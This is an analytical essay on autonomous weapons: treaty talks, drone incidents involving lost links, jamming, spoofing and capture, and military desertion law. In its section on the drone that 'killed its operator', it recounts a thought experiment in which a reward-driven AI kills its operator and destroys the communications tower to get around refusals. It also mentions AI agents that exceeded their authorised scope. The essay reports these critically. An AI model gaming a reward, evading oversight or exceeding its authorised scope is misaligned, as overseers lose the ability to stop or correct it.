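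The longer a weapon searches alone, the more likely it is that the commander's original judgment is out of date. If refugees enter the valley where a loitering munition is searching for tanks, the operator can call off the attack only with a video link. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell, but it usually lands within a minute or two, so the situation has little time to change.

Distinction is easier to apply to a tank or warship, which is a military objective by nature, than to a bus, which is one only while it serves a military purpose. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that has carried soldiers but returned to civilian use before the strike. Software that recognises the bus correctly would still attack a civilian object.

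Autonomous weapons are even harder to use lawfully against people, because a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using them against people would not carry a significant risk of violating the laws of war.

### The experts' text of September 2026

CCW states set up the expert group in 2016. From 2023, its task was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty, according to the *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

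The report describes the weapons it covers by what they are capable of. On the last day, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave his reading of this paragraph for the record. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description and that the purpose the weapon was designed for does not matter. A drone with an unused autonomous mode could therefore count as autonomous under the Geneva report but semi-autonomous under US policy, which considers intended use.

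In the chair's understanding, a weapon sent against a group can fall outside the description if the people planning the attack have identified a particular formation, which counts as a "specific group of targets". The weapon falls within the description if they give it only a category, such as trucks, and it determines which objects belong. This is close to the American approach. However, Turkey put on record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive and open to revision.

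The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". When In den Bosch presented the final version, he spoke of "control and human judgment", and Turkey used the same phrase. If the final text uses that word order, "human" may describe only the judgment, which would allow software to exercise the control. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), however, describes the report as affirming that the law requires both human control and human judgment.

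The December draft also listed ways for states to keep control of these weapons:

- Limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".
- Ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters "without human intervention", including through machine learning during the mission.
- Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" build in a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
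- Confine the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and to "military objects".

The draft did not specify any limits in minutes or square kilometres. It introduced these measures with "should", but it prohibited outright the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Even if a treaty adopted this wording unchanged, a state that set very loose limits could argue that it had complied.

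The report lost several safeguards before the group adopted it, most of them during the group's final session. According to the ICRC, the July draft had already dropped the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others then weakened widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of the weapons.

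RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which retells Guardian reporting, says that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours revising the text and removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified military targets before a strike. This may be the most important deletion for a drone out of contact, because a drone that had lost its link could not have met the requirement for any target it found on its own.

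Human Rights Watch does not list the deactivation clause among the deletions, but its list is short, so the clause may still have been cut or changed. A limit on changing mission parameters apparently did remain, because Turkey was still explaining how it understood such a limit on the last day. In Turkey's view, the drone can act autonomously within parameters that a person approved earlier, and control does not have to be constant and direct.

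### Two tiers of rules, and the Red Cross version

Many states and campaigners favour a two-tier treaty, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The December draft has this structure. It would ban weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law. Its regulations for the rest cover testing, training and limits on use.

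The law of war already forbids every weapon in the draft's upper tier, so the new ban would add little beyond requiring states to apply those rules to this technology and explain how they had done so.

The ICRC wants the upper tier to go further and ban autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. It also wants to ban weapons whose target profile represents a person. For the lower tier, it proposes allowing attacks only on military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

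The ICRC objects to weapons that fire at anyone matching a profile partly because they could be used outside war. Police may normally use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary, and such a weapon could hardly meet that test. The ICRC also expects armed groups and criminals to acquire these weapons once armies develop them.

These rules would prevent an army from ever using autonomous weapons to defend a trench against infantry, even where no civilians remained. An army might object to this real military disadvantage, but it could still use drones whose operators choose the targets. The ban would also be much easier to check than a rule that depended on how well the software recognised surrender.

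### The Russian and American arguments

Russia argues that existing law is enough. At a September preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate accepted that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that human control helps ensure compliance. He saw no convincing reason to add restrictions in advance, and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. He also argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages that can reduce the harm of war.

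There is a sensible case against an early ban. A guided weapon that hits the right vehicle does less damage than a barrage of inaccurate shells, and an early ban could prevent improvements that nobody can yet foresee. But the evidence is thin. The high hit rates that Ukrainian companies report measure whether a drone hits the object it locked on to, not whether that object was a lawful target.

The United States has long preferred a non-binding text. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) records an American proposal for a code of conduct, which won little support at that year's review conference. The US delegation argued that such a text would help clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Governments can also agree on a code more quickly than a treaty and revise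 it more easily as the technology changes.

The Americans also object to the term "human control". Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The best argument for this wording is that the law of war applies to the decisions people make, not to whether they can steer a weapon afterwards. Nobody controls an unguided shell in flight, yet firing one can be lawful. More manual control can make an attack less accurate if the operator is tired or the video is delayed.

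The weakness of the American wording is that a commander can satisfy it by acting carefully and in good faith, yet still release a weapon that nobody can stop. "Judgement and care" describe the commander's conduct, while "control" also includes the commander's ability to affect the weapon after release. The two standards differ most when a drone has lost contact.

### The arguments for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty accept that the law of war already applies, but think it is too general for these weapons. Austria told the September meeting that legal clarity would prevent a "myriad of national approaches". According to Varella, Pakistan argued in March that a safeguard should be judged by whether it meets the challenges of this century, not by whether its wording already appears in the law.

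The history of the mines protocol supports the case for specific rules. The general ban on indiscriminate attacks already applied to scattered mines in 1996, but states still found it useful to write down limits of 30 days, 120 days and one in a thousand. Engineers can test a mine against those numbers, but they cannot test a weapon against a requirement for "context-appropriate" control.

The analogy also has a limit that helps the Russian side, because by 1996 doctors and mine-clearers had decades of evidence about the harm landmines did, while few cases of autonomous attack have been independently confirmed. Treaty supporters reply that waiting for similar evidence would mean waiting until the weapons had harmed people. In Human Rights Watch (2026), three campaign groups called for negotiations on a protocol within one year, before armies come to depend on the weapons.

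### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to begin negotiations on binding rules. According to RBC-Ukraine, they hoped to finish a treaty within a year, and more than 100 states pressed for new law. Ukraine, China and Iran were among those that supported a new protocol or were ready to. China's support may be limited, because in 2021 it wanted to prohibit only the use of these weapons.

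The same report lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement. The United States also opposed a binding treaty and suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate. Diplomats anonymously told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept. The diplomats were describing their opponents, so this is only one side's account of Russia's motives.

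The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. A News reports that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

The 2021 conference had already told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures. The new mandate is stronger because it names an instrument and sets a deadline. But Russia, the United States or any other country can still refuse a treaty in 2028.

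Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and urged states to begin work at once. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the talks survived but missed the end-of-2026 deadline that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set for a binding agreement.

### Votes at the UN General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by vote, so a few states cannot block its resolutions. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved resolutions on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025, while Russia voted against every time.

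In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution. According to A News, the Red Cross says 163 states support its call to negotiate an instrument.

That figure is much higher than the number of states that campaigners counted as ready to negotiate within the CCW, which Human Rights Watch put at 76 in September. Of those, 70 were CCW parties, about 55 percent of the membership. Such General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so a government can vote for one and still oppose a treaty. Even so, the votes suggest that the main obstacle to negotiations is the consensus rule rather than a lack of support.

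Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. In 1997, another group of states went outside the CCW to write a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, and five European members that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, had left it by early 2026. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard quickly, but it would not bind Russia, which may already be using them. Russia's preference for the CCW, where it has a veto, therefore has some merit even for states that distrust its motives.

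### Must a drone shut down when it loses contact?

In the earlier example, a commander sent an armed loitering munition to search one valley for 20 minutes. If jamming cuts its link after five minutes, the December draft does not require it to shut down. It can keep searching for the other 15 minutes, as long as the commander can still anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

The deactivation clause matters mainly before launch, since nobody can switch the drone off remotely once the link fails. A state that expects jamming should therefore install a timer or another onboard shutoff mechanism, but the draft does not specify when the mechanism must act.

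The Red Cross is stricter. Since 2021 it has also recommended that people effectively supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time and deactivate it. They can do neither when a drone is out of contact, so on a strict reading it should then stop looking for targets. The table compares these approaches with the 1907 convention, which does not apply to drones but offers an analogy.

| What the drone does without a link | By analogy with the 1907 rules | December 2025 draft | Red Cross recommendations |
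|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes an attack on a truck that the operator marked | Allowed, like a torpedo's run, but the drone must become harmless if it misses | Probably outside the draft, because a person chose the target | Probably outside the definition |
| Searches the valley for tanks until the 20 minutes are up | Allowed for up to an hour, like a drifting mine | Allowed if its effects remain limited | A permitted type of target, but nobody can supervise the drone |
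| Searches the valley for people | Allowed for up to an hour | Allowed only if the attack can comply with the law of war | Banned, with or without a link |
| Keeps searching after 20 minutes | Allowed until the hour ends | Outside the limits that the commander set | Outside the limits, with nobody able to intervene |

A rule that every drone must shut down when it loses contact would be simple, but it would make jamming a nearly perfect defence. It would also ban any armed drone without a radio, and Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U has none. States that rely on terminal guidance to get through jamming would be unlikely to accept it.

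A narrower rule would fit the older treaties better. The drone could finish an attack on a target a person had already chosen, if only seconds remained. It could not choose a new target after losing contact, and its warhead would have to become safe if it missed or reached its limits. Armies would still have to give up some attacks on real military targets, but the rule would apply when nobody could call off a mistaken attack.

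A rule on shutting down armed drones would have to cover the warhead and the search software separately from the engine. A drone that switches off its engine over a town can kill the people it falls on, even if its warhead is disarmed. It is often better for the drone to disarm its warhead and fly home, provided that it can still navigate there.

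## How a drone comes to operate outside its licence

A drone usually operates outside its licence because its link or navigation has failed, an enemy has interfered with it, or a person has made a mistake. Some operators break the licence on purpose. Most of the best-known runaway drones crashed or strayed into another state's airspace without hurting anyone. Drones have done far more harm while working properly, when their operators attacked the wrong people.

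### Failure and unintended engagement

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The word "perceived" matters because a crew that wrongly believes it has lost control may abandon a mission, just as it would after a real fault. Because the definition includes what was intended, a drone can follow its code exactly and still fail if its crew meant it to do something else.

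The term "unintended engagement" covers attacks on the wrong target and also collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A missile that hits the right truck can therefore count if the blast kills too many bystanders. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced, covered only force "resulting in damage". The 2023 definition has no such condition, so it also covers a missile fired at a bus by mistake, even if it misses.

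Friendly fire also counts as operating outside the licence. Gallego (2026) put it first among his questions about the planned revision of the directive, and he asked about semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets as well as fully autonomous weapons.

Many failures involve no engagement, such as a lost drone that crashes in a desert. Mistaken identity is harder to classify. On 29 August 2021, an American Reaper crew destroyed a white car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The equipment worked, but the military, which had followed the car for hours, wrongly believed the driver was preparing a bomb attack. He worked for an American aid group. The Pentagon admitted its mistake 19 days later. The crew meant to hit that car but did not mean to kill an aid worker and his family, so whether the engagement was "unintended" depends on how one describes the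 target.

The definitions also leave gaps. An operator who deliberately attacks civilians has not caused an unintended engagement, and the directive excludes unarmed aircraft, so it does not cover several of the cases below.

### What a drone does when its link fails

A drone's uplink carries the crew's commands, and its downlink returns video and flight data. If only the downlink fails, the drone still receives commands, but the crew cannot see what it is doing. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*, a report on a Reaper that crashed in May 2017, explains that a Reaper starts its emergency routine only when it loses the uplink. A crew that has lost the downlink may therefore have to cut the uplink to start the routine.

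The Air Force calls this routine an emergency mission. It is a stored route that the pilot sends to the drone and updates as the flight goes on. On a large drone, the sequence typically works like this:

1. The onboard computer measures the time since the last valid command and treats the link as lost after a set delay.
2. The drone climbs or circles, since extra height can clear a hill that is blocking the radio signal.
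3. If no command arrives, the autopilot follows the stored route. Planners try to keep this route away from towns and other aircraft.
4. Near the base, a local crew takes over by short-range radio or the drone lands automatically. If neither happens, it circles until its fuel runs out.

Small drones have simpler settings, and the best choice depends on the mission.

| Setting after the link fails | Why a unit might choose it | How it can go wrong |
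|---|---|---|
| Fly home | It may save the drone | The stored home position may be out of date, or an enemy may follow the drone to its launch site |
| Circle and wait | The link may come back | The fuel may run out over a town |
| Land at once | The drone goes no further off course | It may land on a road or in enemy territory |
| Continue the mission | Jamming does not stop the attack | Nobody can call the attack off |
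| Crash or self-destruct | The enemy gets less from the wreck | Debris may fall on people |

Most of these settings also depend on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam at the same time as the link.

### Return routines that did not work

The Fire Scout is a US Navy helicopter drone with a maximum weight of 3,150 pounds (about 1.4 tonnes). On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with one about 75 minutes into a test flight, FlightGlobal reported. Its software should have brought it back to the airfield, but it flew north-west towards Washington.

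The helicopter flew about 23 miles (37 kilometres) at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the capital's restricted airspace, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. IEEE Spectrum reported that the Navy took about half an hour to regain control and that fighters were nearly sent to intercept it. The operator restored the link by switching to another ground control station and landed the helicopter at a nearby Navy airfield.

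The flight harmed nobody, and no conflicts with crewed aircraft were reported. The Navy traced the problem to a software anomaly and restricted further Fire Scout flights. In AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, a Navy spokesman says the programmed return "did not happen as planned". The link and the safeguard against losing it had failed on the same flight. The second control station, which did not depend on the faulty routine, ended the incident.

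Regaining the link does not always prevent a crash. In March 2016, a Predator on a combat support mission stopped responding after its control station locked up and its return data link failed. The crew regained control while working through a checklist but misread the flight control settings, and the Predator crashed, according to Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force responsible for these aircraft. This is an example of what the directive calls "faulty human-machine interaction", because the display gave the crew too little help in choosing the right commands.

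Another Predator disappeared on 4 September 2017, about 16 hours into a mission in the Middle East region. A new crew in Nevada had taken over the controls and, within a minute, lost both video and command links. Radar controllers and a fighter in the area searched near the drone's last known position and along its emergency route, but could not identify it with certainty. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives no cause beyond a lost link and an inability to restore it "for unknown reasons". The Predator had flown for more than 25,000 hours, and its maintenance records showed no relevant problem.

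Almost a year later, investigators had found no wreckage and could not say where the aircraft had come down, though they knew of no injuries or property damage. The drone may have flown its emergency route for a time or crossed a border. Without a track or wreckage, nobody can establish which limits it broke.

When an armed drone is lost, other people may find its weapons. In April 2009, a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact, failed to return to its base and crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). The military recovered the wreckage, but local people or enemy fighters could have reached it first and found a live missile.

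### The Shadow that flew to Colorado

On 31 January 2017, soldiers training at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona lost contact with a Shadow, an unarmed surveillance drone weighing about 450 pounds (204 kilograms). They searched without success, and the Army concluded that it had probably crashed and broken up nearby. Nine days later a hiker found the drone, missing a wing, in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, about 600 miles away (CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*).

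Fortune (2017) found the distance surprising because the Shadow's normal range was 77 miles and it had climbed above 12,000 feet to cross several mountain ranges. But that range is probably limited by the radio link rather than the fuel. According to Fort Huachuca, a Shadow can stay in the air for eight or nine hours. To cover 600 miles in that time, it would have to average 67 to 75 miles an hour, which is plausible for a small propeller aircraft.

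The drone had left its training area and flown, with nobody in control, through airspace it shared with civil aircraft. KGUN 9's *Fort Huachuca finds missing drone in Colorado* reported that it injured no one. The Army investigated why the drone had lost its connection. The wrong guess about its location was also a failure, because the Army could have warned air traffic controllers along its possible routes if it had recognised that the drone might still be flying.

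### Drones shot down by their owners

A state can destroy a drone it can no longer control. On 13 September 2009, a Reaper on a combat mission in Afghanistan stopped responding and stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. A crewed American aircraft brought it down over a remote northern area, where it hit a mountainside, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. There were no reports of civilian injuries or damage.

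Later accounts add that the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan. The Air Force sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram air base as a last resort, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which relies on leaked Pentagon papers. The pilot fired a Sidewinder air-to-air missile. According to the *New York Times* account of those papers, the missile destroyed the engine, the satellite link then came back, and the ground crew steered the drone into the mountain.

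In Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, an Air Force spokesman says the order to fire on the Reaper came only after his colleagues had exhausted all options for regaining control. The headline uses the military term for absence without leave, but the official statement describes only a loss of "positive control" and does not explain why no emergency route turned the drone back. The relevant limit was the border with Tajikistan, which had not agreed to let an uncontrolled American drone carry weapons into its airspace.

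Russia apparently did something similar on 5 October 2024, when one of its fighters shot down an S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealth attack drone still in development, near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. Video from the ground showed two aircraft close together before the missile struck. The S-70 had crossed the front line into Ukrainian-held territory, and many analysts concluded that its operators had lost control of it and that Russia shot it down to keep its technology secret.

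Russia did not publicly confirm that explanation, so the cause remains an inference from the video and the location. If secrecy was the aim, the shootdown only partly succeeded, because the wreckage fell on the Ukrainian side, where specialists recovered parts of the drone and of a glide bomb. News reports of the crash mentioned no deaths.

Both shootdowns depended on a fighter being close enough to catch a large, expensive drone. An army that launches thousands of small drones cannot send a jet after each one that stops responding, so it has to rely on timers and other onboard safeguards.

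### Jamming and false navigation signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them in noise and stop the receiver from calculating a position. Spoofing means broadcasting false signals that the receiver accepts as real. An attacker can start with signals that match the true position and then shift them gradually, so that the autopilot steers off course to correct an error that does not exist.

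Many military drones have inertial navigation as well as satellite navigation. The inertial system estimates position from measured turns and accelerations. It works without outside signals, but its small errors grow with time. Designers can program the drone to compare the two positions and treat a sudden disagreement as suspect. A slow shift in the satellite position is harder to detect because it resembles the inertial system's ordinary drift.

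Russian attacks on Ukraine provide good evidence of diverted drones. Ukraine's air force counted 188 Russian drones on the night of 25–26 November 2024. It said it had shot down 76, more than 90 had disappeared from tracking, probably because of electronic warfare, and five had headed for Belarus. Russian planners are unlikely to have sent drones to Belarus, which is Russia's ally. These five broke the limits Russia had set, as well as limits on entering Belarus.

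Intention is much harder to judge when a Russian drone enters a state that Russia regards as hostile. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, around 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down some of them, and Poland closed several airports. Nobody died, but a house in the village of Wyryki was badly damaged. Polish media later reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had hit the house.

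Poland called the incursion deliberate. Russia said it had not planned to attack targets in Poland, while Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course. An accident is less plausible for some 20 drones in one night than for one or two. But a single spoofer can mislead many receivers at once, so the number alone does not prove that Russia meant them to cross the border. The coordinates stored in each drone before launch would be stronger evidence.

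Three days later a Russian drone spent about 50 minutes in Romanian airspace. Romanian F-16 pilots followed it and had permission to fire, but held back because of the danger to people below. The drone flew back towards Ukraine. A state in this position has to decide whether falling debris would be more dangerous than the drone itself.

Ukrainian drones stray as well. On 25 March 2026, during Ukrainian attacks on Russia's Baltic ports, a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in north-eastern Estonia. Estonian officials said it had come from Russian airspace and that nobody had aimed it at Estonia. Stray Ukrainian drones also came down in Latvia and Lithuania that week. No injuries were reported. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian electronic warfare, which is plausible near heavily defended ports, though a fault in the drone could produce the same result.

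The neighbouring state had not consented in any of these cases. A drone can violate a state's airspace without a hostile purpose, and the owner's explanation does not make the intrusion lawful. The explanation does affect how the neighbour should respond, since a state would treat an attack very differently from a navigation error.

### The Tu-141 that reached Zagreb

A drone that flies without a remote pilot can also stray. The Tu-141 is a jet-powered Soviet reconnaissance drone from the 1970s that weighs more than five tonnes. Its autopilot follows a route that the crew enters before launch, and the drone is supposed to land by parachute.

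On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Tu-141 drone flew from Ukraine across Romania and Hungary into Croatia. Late that night it crashed near a student residence in Zagreb, damaging about 40 parked cars but injuring nobody. Croatian officials said it had been carrying a bomb. Ukraine and Russia each denied that the drone was theirs, so no owner explained the flight or accepted responsibility.

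Ukraine was known to operate the type, but the public evidence does not show whether the autopilot failed or someone entered the wrong route. The two could look the same from the ground. Either way, the drone crossed the airspace of three NATO states without their consent, and it might have been impossible to turn back by radio.

### Capture and the disputed case of the RQ-170

An enemy that captures a drone can study it or fly it. Both armies in Ukraine reuse captured quadcopters. The captor does not inherit the original user's permissions, and neither does someone who receives a drone from its buyer. A review of how American crews will use a drone does not cover how an enemy will use it after capture.

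The most famous capture was of an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth surveillance drone. In December 2011, Iran announced that it had the aircraft and showed it on television, apparently almost intact. NATO first said a drone had been lost on a flight over western Afghanistan, but American officials later told reporters that the aircraft had been on a CIA mission over Iran.

Iranian officials said that an electronic warfare unit had taken control of the drone. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that his colleagues had jammed the link, which switched the drone to autopilot, and then fed it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. He said that its underside was damaged because the altitudes of the two places differed by a few metres.

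American officials blamed a malfunction and doubted that Iran had the skill to take over the aircraft. The engineer's account is technically possible, but he offered no independent proof. In June 2012, University of Texas researchers showed that spoofing could work on a small civilian helicopter drone by making its receiver register a false climb. The autopilot then descended until a safety pilot intervened. Their test used the open civilian signal, but American military receivers can also use encrypted signals that are much harder to fake. An attacker might jam those in the hope that the receiver falls back on the civilian signal, but it is not publicly known whether the RQ-170 would have done so.

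The near-intact airframe is consistent with both a guided landing and a stable aircraft gliding down after a fault, so it does not settle the dispute either. Iran never released flight data that would distinguish the two.

If the CIA account is right, the drone crossed into Iran on its owner's orders, though without Iran's permission, and broke the limits the United States had set for it only when it failed to come back. President Obama asked for its return, and Iran refused. The incident harmed nobody directly, though Iran later produced drones that it presented as copies.

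### Misuse by operators

Operators sometimes use a working drone to do what the law forbids. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry reported that Russian operators had been attacking civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson since July 2024. They used small drones with live cameras to drop explosives on ambulances and on civilians who were walking, cycling or driving. The commission counted almost 150 civilian deaths and hundreds of injuries. It concluded that the attacks were widespread and systematic and amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. Russia denies targeting civilians.

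The live video is important evidence against an innocent explanation. A pilot who follows one person along a street until the drone is overhead can usually see whether that person is armed. A few such strikes could be errors, but the commission found the same conduct in many places over many months. Some of the footage appeared on Russian Telegram channels with captions celebrating the attacks.

These operators broke the ban on attacking civilians, whether or not commanders ordered the strikes. Orders still matter for tracing the cause. Closer supervision might have stopped pilots who were acting alone, but if the attacks followed a policy, the supervisors helped cause them.

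Software limits would have offered little protection here, because a stored boundary around Kherson would not have separated soldiers from civilians inside it.

### A task that someone specified badly

A drone can crash while following its instructions, as a Reaper did in May 2017. One crew flew it by satellite during its mission, and another crew near the runway took over by short-range radio for the landing. At the handover, the new pilot had to replace the old emergency mission with one suited to the local airfield. He selected the starting point, tried to send the new route and told his colleagues that he had sent it.

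U.S. Air Force investigators concluded that the aircraft never received the new route. The pilot's display had briefly shown a message that the station was transmitting, but this evidently did not prove that the transfer had worked. The pilot then switched off the satellite modem before landing. Local crews often did this to free their distant colleagues for other work, but the checklist did not require it until the drone was on the ground.

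About 20 minutes after the handover, another Reaper on the ground began transmitting at high power and drowned out the downlink. The crew could no longer see what their aircraft was doing. They followed the emergency procedure and cut the uplink, which started the previous crew's emergency mission, still in the drone's memory. The Reaper turned away from the runway and flew off with its downlink transmitters disabled, as the old route required.

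Nobody had deleted the waypoints that the drone no longer needed, and it did not have enough fuel to visit them all and return. It crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed. The Air Force lost an aircraft worth about $10.3 million and never recovered the wreckage, but it reported no injuries or damage to civilian property.

The investigators named the radio interference and the failed transfer as the causes, and the early modem shutdown and undeleted waypoints as contributing factors. Checking that there was enough fuel for the stored route might have saved the aircraft despite the other mistakes. The emergency software ran as designed, but the result was a failure under the directive because the aircraft did not do what its current crew intended.

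Software that recognises targets can have the same weakness with worse consequences, for example if a crew tells it to attack trucks and forgets to exclude an aid convoy. Tests can find a missing instruction only if somebody thinks of the situation in advance. In the federal audit of ten Pentagon AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, KJZZ reported. As of February 2026, the division that teaches the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

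### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a story about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. In the story, the drone's operator sometimes refused permission to attack, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers added a penalty for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

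News outlets around the world reported this as a simulation the Air Force had run, but the Air Force denied running one. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. No drone killed anyone, even in a simulation, so the story is not evidence of how military drones behave.

It does illustrate a real problem in reinforcement learning, a method that trains software by rewarding actions that raise a score. If the score counts destroyed missile sites but not obeying the operator, training may favour actions that bypass the operator. Penalising one such action can leave others available, as in the tower example. A better score would also reward the drone for stopping when told to.

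For the story to come true, the software would need control over what it attacks, including people and equipment on its own side, and some way to learn that removing the operator raised its score. Terminal guidance of the kind common in Ukraine does not give software that control.

Software agents, AI programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026. Those incidents do not show that fielded drones do the same. This is because the agents were general-purpose systems that could take many different actions on computer networks, while the software known to fly most military drones performs a few narrow tasks, such as holding a course or following a marked vehicle.

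## What desertion is, and whether a machine can commit it

Desertion is the military crime of being absent without permission with a further intention, such as never to return or to avoid dangerous service. Although drones are often not where their commanders want them, no military drone now known to be in service can desert, because it cannot owe anyone a duty and its software does not form the required intention. The claim about intention is easier to dispute than the claim about duty, and more capable software could weaken both.

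### Desertion in American and British law

The Uniform Code of Military Justice is the federal law that governs American servicemembers. Article 85, in the text of the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Art. 85. Desertion* (2024), applies to "any member of the armed forces". It lists four kinds of conduct:

1. Going or staying absent without authority, with the intent to stay away permanently.
2. Quitting a unit or place of duty to avoid hazardous duty or to shirk important service.
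3. Joining another American force without disclosing the existing service, or joining a foreign one without American permission.
4. Leaving for good as an officer who has offered to resign but has not yet had notice that the resignation is accepted.

The clause about joining another force gives prosecutors a way to prove that somebody meant to leave for good. It does not create a separate crime, according to the Department of Defense's *Punitive Articles*, the part of the American court-martial manual that explains each offence.

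To convict a person of leaving for good, prosecutors must prove that the person was absent without authority and, at some point during the absence, intended never to return. A soldier who leaves on Monday meaning never to return, then changes her mind and reports back on Tuesday, has still deserted, although her quick return may count in her favour.

Avoiding a dangerous duty requires different proof. The duty must be hazardous or the service important, and the accused must have known that it was coming and left in order to avoid it. The accused need not intend to stay away permanently. Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier, walked off his outpost in Afghanistan in June 2009. He said he had meant to reach a larger base and report bad leadership, but the Taliban captured him and held him for almost five years. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to this kind of desertion and to misbehaviour before the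 enemy. (A federal judge set the conviction aside in 2023 because the military judge had failed to disclose a job application to the government.)

Combat is the obvious example of hazardous duty. The manual also lists sailing for certain foreign postings, riot duty and protecting property in a great public disaster. Drill and target practice do not ordinarily qualify.

Under section 8 of Britain's *Armed Forces Act 2006*, a "person subject to service law" deserts if they are absent without leave and intend either to stay away permanently or to avoid a period of active service. Active service means service in an operation against an enemy, an operation outside the British Islands to protect life or property, or the military occupation of a foreign country.

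The British test depends on whether the soldier is avoiding active service, whether or not that service is dangerous. A soldier who goes absent to avoid a quiet occupation abroad has deserted under British law, while an American court-martial would have to decide whether the occupation was hazardous or important. A British soldier who goes absent to avoid flood relief at home is not avoiding active service, though the same conduct could be desertion under the American rule.

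An American deserter can face the death penalty in time of war. Otherwise the maximum is five years' confinement for avoiding hazardous duty or important service, and for leaving permanently, three years if the authorities caught the deserter and two if not. In Britain the maximum is life imprisonment for avoiding active service and two years in other cases.

Desertion is older than either statute. In an opinion on FindLaw, a US Army appeals court called it "a uniquely military offense" whose elements have changed little since Article 85 set them out.

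### How a court infers the intention

Few deserters announce their plans, so courts usually infer them from behaviour. The Department of Defense's manual lists circumstances that suggest the accused planned to leave for good, such as being away for a long time, getting rid of a uniform, buying a ticket to a distant place, or passing up an easy chance to surrender. Other circumstances suggest the opposite, such as a long and excellent record or valuable belongings left in the barracks.

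A long absence does not prove desertion by itself. A personnel record that labels someone a "deserter" does not prove it either, because a clerk may have entered the word without knowing why the person left.

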